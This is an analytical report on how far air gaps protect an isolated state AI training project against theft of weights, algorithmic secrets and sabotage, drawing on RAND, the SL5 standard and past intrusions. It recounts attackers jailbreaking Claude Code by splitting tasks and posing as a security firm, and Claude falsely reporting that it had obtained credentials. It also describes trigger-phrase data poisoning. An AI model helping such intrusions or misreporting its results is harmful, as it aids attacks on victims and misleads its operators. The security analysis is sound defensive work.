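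These numbers are invented, but their direction matches official forecasts. According to Tech Monitor, a British intelligence assessment declassified in 2025 forecast that AI would shorten the already brief time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers use it. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, which a site that brings in updates by hand will rarely manage.

A large effort to find and fix software flaws could make isolated networks less safe for a while. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, it also started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of tests. Even so, a large number of fixes helps connected customers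 first and gives attackers more flaws to study before isolated customers catch up.

The exposure matters only if an attacker can cross the air gap again to deliver the new attack. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The NCSC treats disconnection as a remedy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh advises taking old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, fix or monitor them properly. This is sensible for each system, but if a government moves all its old machines behind one air gap, malware that gets in can spread easily between them.

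### Attacks that depend on a live connection

The known attacks that were run largely by AI used models in the cloud. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

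The model ran on Anthropic's servers, and its commands reached the victims over the internet. An air gap breaks that connection, so this method would fail against an isolated network for the same reason that Agent.btz could not contact its operators. Anthropic could also see what the group was doing and close its accounts, a risk that malware carrying its own model would avoid.

Later cases appear to follow the same pattern. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, gives few details of the case and argues in the same document for more spending on AI attack and defence. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets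 of AI-assisted attacks. Neither account suggests that an air-gapped network was involved.

Cloud models can still help with the part of an air-gap operation that takes place on internet-connected computers. If one in 200 infected government computers belongs to someone who carries drives to the isolated network, an attacker who infects 20 computers has about a 10% chance of reaching such a person. If AI lets him infect 200 with the same staff, the chance rises to about 63%. He still depends on that person to carry the drive across.

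AI increases the risk to connected networks more than to isolated ones, since attackers can use the best available model against them directly, for as long as they like. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help. So AI probably increases the advantage of having an air gap, even though it makes one less protective than it was.

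### Would a state use it?

None of the air-gap toolkits that ESET, Kaspersky and Zscaler have described uses an AI model to choose its actions, and the studies of malware that uses small models were done in laboratories. This is weak evidence that no attacker has tried it, because the GoldenJackal embassy toolkit took more than five years to become public, and capable small models have existed for less time than that.

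An intelligence service might choose not to use malware directed by an AI model, because once the malware was inside an isolated network, the service could not stop it from doing something stupid or provocative until the next drive arrived, and perhaps not even then. Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers even though its makers had written limits on its spread into the code. Malware that used a model to choose where to spread would be harder to test beforehand. The risk of exposure may matter little to a government that wants to wreck a rival's project in a crisis, but a spy who hopes to stay hidden for years has more reason to prefer a simple program that only copies files.

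## How far do these cases apply to an isolated AI project?

Nobody has published a case of intruders getting into an isolated AI training site. The known cases come from embassies, military networks and a centrifuge plant, which differ from such a site in what they hold, what goes in and out, and who works there. How far they apply depends mostly on what the intruder wants, because an intruder would need a different route to copy a model, steal an idea or ruin a training run.

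### What RAND found about isolation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, examines what it would take to stop thieves of different abilities from copying a leading AI model. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and lists 38 routes to the weights. Reaching an air-gapped network digitally is only one of them, and many of the others, such as bribery, tampered equipment, leaking signals and unguarded spare copies, can also work against an isolated network.

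RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and described a security level that should stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Inside the organisation |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Only on servers, never on laptops |
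| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | On dedicated devices, behind a restricted interface |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | On a completely isolated network |

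Only Level 5 includes complete network isolation, along with many other measures, such as supervision of everyone who enters and eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve Level 5, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND therefore treats isolation as necessary against such a state, but far from sufficient.

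One unnamed expert told RAND that automated tests on secret and top-secret networks found unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. RAND does not say how many networks the figure covers or how long the connections lasted, but the figure suggests that the South Korean military's forgotten connection was an extreme case of a common fault.

The RAND study covers only theft and deliberately leaves out sabotage, so its levels don't show how well isolation would protect a training run from damage.

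### What has changed since 2024

Later work has extended the study to other threats, mostly with new designs rather than new evidence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for Level 5 that cover tampering and disruption as well as theft. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, includes security engineers from AI companies and wants Level 5 to be available by 2028 or 2029.

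Their design puts the whole project on an air-gapped network and keeps the weights in "enclaves" inside it. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the project has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit travels on encrypted disks. Incoming data stay in a physically separate staging area until software has screened them.

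Parts of this design are not strictly air-gapped. The network may join several sites over encrypted links, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, and the enclaves exchange code and results with the rest of the network through a controlled connection. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against attack by a state.

RAND has become more optimistic about data centers that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a Level 5 facility of this kind, with fixed software and few connections, is possible today with proven technology. Researchers at a training site change their software every day, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to training sites.

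Other recent assessments are more pessimistic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers, and that securing the hardware supply chain would probably take years.

Official US standards are at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a first draft. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the analysis, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the Level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for Level 3.

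A government project would start with some advantages over the companies these authors had in mind. It could use NSA-certified encryption devices and official security clearances, whereas Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting of staff is good enough.

### How an AI cluster differs from the breached networks

The toolkits in ESET's study attacked Windows and would not work on the large clusters of Linux servers that AI developers use to train their models. Using Linux gives only limited protection, though. Velvet Ant stayed on Linux machines for years, and an AI site would probably also have Windows computers on some desks and in the building's control rooms.

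The software on a cluster also has weaknesses. RAND warns that AI developers work fast and depend on many public components that nobody has fully checked. In one attack, someone put a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, and it collected sensitive data from the computers that installed it. An isolated site that copied that version in from a disc would have brought in the malware too, though the malware could not have sent the data out.

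Clusters are also far more uniform than office networks, since thousands of servers usually run the same software. An intruder who altered the master copy of that software could reach all of them at once. But the owner could also check every server against one list of software fingerprints, which would be much harder on a ministry's mixture of old and new machines.

An isolated AI project differs most from these cases in how much data it brings in. An embassy's isolated computer might need a few documents a day, which a person could inspect. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, which would be more than three billion pages of text. Only software could screen that much, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

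This flow also weakens one obstacle of an air gap, the intruder's wait for somebody to carry each command across. A project that copies large parts of the web every week would bring in text that anyone can publish, so malware already inside could look there for instructions. Getting a reply out would be no easier, so the attacker could choose when to act but could not see what happened.

Most of the files stolen in the known cases were documents, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. An AI project also has many small secrets, but the weights, its most expensive one, are unusually hard to smuggle out.

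Finally, SIPRNet had users at bases around the world, some of whom bought their USB drives in Afghan markets. A single new training site could have one set of guards and a complete list of its computers. This advantage shrinks as the project grows. Some of RAND's experts insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought a limit that low was neither feasible nor necessary. If the project opens offices elsewhere to attract researchers, it will have distant users too, as SIPRNet did.

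### One project and four aims

Suppose a government trains its best models on one isolated Linux cluster. The site is new and well guarded, and 1,500 people work there. A training run lasts four months and produces a one-terabyte model. Data and code arrive on disks every day, contractors replace broken parts, and each finished model goes to another agency on an encrypted disk. A hostile state might have any of four aims.

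| Aim | Route the record best supports | Difficulty that isolation adds | Effect of missing cloud defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | An insider, or the disk that takes the model out | A lot | Small at the site; larger at the agency that receives the model |
| Steal a short algorithmic secret | A recruited or careless researcher | Very little | Almost none |
| Halt training once | Power, cooling or a supplied part | Little | Small at the site; larger at suppliers and the power company |
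| Degrade training quietly for months | Tampered software or equipment, or an insider | The most | Small, because the attack would be made for one site |

A clerk's USB stick is a poor way to steal a terabyte of model weights, and a covert channel would take centuries. Insiders such as Harold Martin are better precedents. He allegedly took 50 terabytes, many times what this thief needs, though perhaps not all of it came from isolated computers. The encrypted disk is also vulnerable on its way to the other agency, if the thief can get the key.

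Hardware limits on outgoing data would close the remaining network routes, but they also restrict legitimate work. A limit that makes a terabyte take a year to leave allows out about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens of text. About 160 AI agents, each sending out 50 tokens a second, would use all of that, and an automated laboratory might need thousands of agents. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only summaries and final results.

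The *International AI Safety Report* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023 after Meta had given copies to outside researchers. This fits the idea that copies held by others are easier to steal than the original, but the leak did not involve an isolated network.

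An air gap hardly matters when the target is a short secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to training techniques and design know-how. It lists 44 routes for stealing them, including former employees, looking over a researcher's shoulder and conversations at conferences. The 20 experts at its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat, and they discussed how a person can explain such an insight in a 30-minute call.

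Stealing an AI project's algorithms can help a rival a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of improvements would need only about a third as much computing power for the same result. The rival would need chips and engineers to use the improvements, but a state with its own AI project would have both.

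Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating such insights completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Their highest level bans remote work on them, restricts travel and includes on-site living quarters. An air gap alone provides none of these measures, and neither would cloud-connected AI defence software on the cluster. Such software could still protect researchers' own phones and laptops, which remain connected to the internet whatever the project does.

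Briefly halting training once does little harm, because training software regularly saves its progress. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A saboteur who wants to delay the project by months must break something that takes months to replace. If that is a power transformer outside the fence, the air gap gives no protection. Malware already inside the network could also act on a timer, without receiving commands from outside.

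RAND describes how attackers can also disrupt an important service on purpose so that staff, hurrying to repair it, connect an outside device to the isolated network. Level 5 forbids connecting such a device even during a critical failure. The exemption for the drone crews at Creech suggests that this rule might not last long if a failure halted a four-month training run.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists sabotage or poisoning of training runs among the most damaging threats to AI data centres. Stuxnet is the obvious precedent for quietly degrading a training run, but isolation would probably hinder a similar attack more than it hindered Stuxnet. Stuxnet's first two waves were eight months apart, twice the length of this whole training run. Its makers also knew what speed would break the centrifuges, whereas nobody outside the project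 could say how much interference would spoil the model without alerting its engineers.

Poisoned training data would avoid some of these problems, because the project itself would carry the data in. In October 2025 Anthropic and AISI, working with the Alan Turing Institute, reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and it behaved normally without the phrase. This is good evidence that someone can plant a hidden fault with little data, but not that the same method would make a model worse in general.

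The project's best defence would be its own checks. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the engineers repeat 1,000 of them, chosen at random, on separate machines. If malware had noticeably altered 1% of the steps, they would almost certainly catch at least one. If it had altered 0.1%, the chance would be about 63%. Repeating a step would not reveal poisoned data, because both machines would use the same data. Cloud defences would add little against either altered steps or poisoned data.

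### Power, cooling and supplied hardware

The attackers at Natanz targeted the equipment that turned the rotors rather than files. The closest equivalent at an AI site is the machinery that powers and cools the chips, which also depends on embedded controllers, specialist suppliers and visiting engineers. A government could isolate its cluster perfectly and still leave the cooling pumps on a building network through which the manufacturer services them over the internet.

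The parallel is limited because a centrifuge rotor can shatter if it spins too fast, whereas a modern AI chip slows down or switches itself off when it overheats. A saboteur would probably do better to attack pumps, generators or transformers, which can take many months to replace.

No public record shows anyone sabotaging an AI site in this way. The best-known warning is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, and predicts that China would delay shipments of the spare parts. The public version omits the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check the claim, and Gladstone's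 business gives it some reason to stress the danger.

Harris and Harris also say that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers, in a passage quoted by Popular Information's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*. The US National Intelligence Council was more cautious in 2021, saying that China's position as the leading supplier of advanced grid components created a risk, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*. Neither account reports that anyone has used such a back door. Krejsa writes more broadly, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, that America's AI expansion depends on an ageing grid whose designers did not plan for today's level of digital connection.

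The evidence outside AI is much stronger, and some of it comes from Natanz. Iran's atomic energy chief said in 2007 that tampering with imported power supplies had destroyed about 50 centrifuges the year before. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the plant's underground halls, and Iran blamed Israel. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that restoring production would take at least nine months. The attack did not stop the programme, and within days Iran began enriching uranium to a higher level than ever before.

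Attacks on power and supplied hardware have worked elsewhere too. In December 2015 hackers got in through connected office computers and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israel had arranged for explosives to be hidden inside them before Hezbollah bought them. Hezbollah had chosen pagers partly because Israel could track mobile phones, and avoiding that connection had made its members depend more heavily on one supplier.

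An AI project can reduce these risks by running its own generators, storing spare transformers and buying from several manufacturers. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend X-raying and electrically testing critical components before use. These precautions take time and money, and a project would need them with or without an air gap.

### Can a state rely on sabotage?

Isolation could make sabotage unreliable even if intruders can get in. To spoil a training run, a state must get its code inside, reach the right machines, match software that changes every day, evade the engineers' checks and do its damage before the run ends. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of success, the plan would work about 17% of the time, and the state might never learn whether it had worked. Stuxnet's makers had years to prepare against a plant whose centrifuges hardly changed, yet Iran's stockpile of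 enriched uranium kept growing. A government that feared a rival's next model would be reckless to rely on such a plan for its safety.

The opposing argument begins with how many routes a state can try at once. An attacker in RAND's top category has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion for a single operation. If 30 routes each had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time. Such a state can also start before the air gap exists, while the project is still building its site, hiring staff and ordering chips, and it can reuse tools it developed for other targets. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the public had never heard about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of.

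Both calculations use invented numbers and assume that the steps or routes are independent. RAND's experts disagreed just as widely about theft. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The two sides are partly arguing about different goals for an attacker. Attackers have hit Natanz with tampered power supplies, a worm and an explosion, which supports the view that a determined state will eventually do some damage. This history is much weaker evidence that a state could quietly ruin one particular training run within four months. A saboteur who breaks a transformer outside the fence skips most of the five steps, so the 17% applies only to quieter attacks.

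The poor odds matter less if the attacker doesn't need to succeed the first time. Four independent attempts at 17% each would succeed at least once about half the time. That might be enough for a state that only wants to slow a rival down and doesn't mind failing, but not for one that has to stop a particular model before it is finished.
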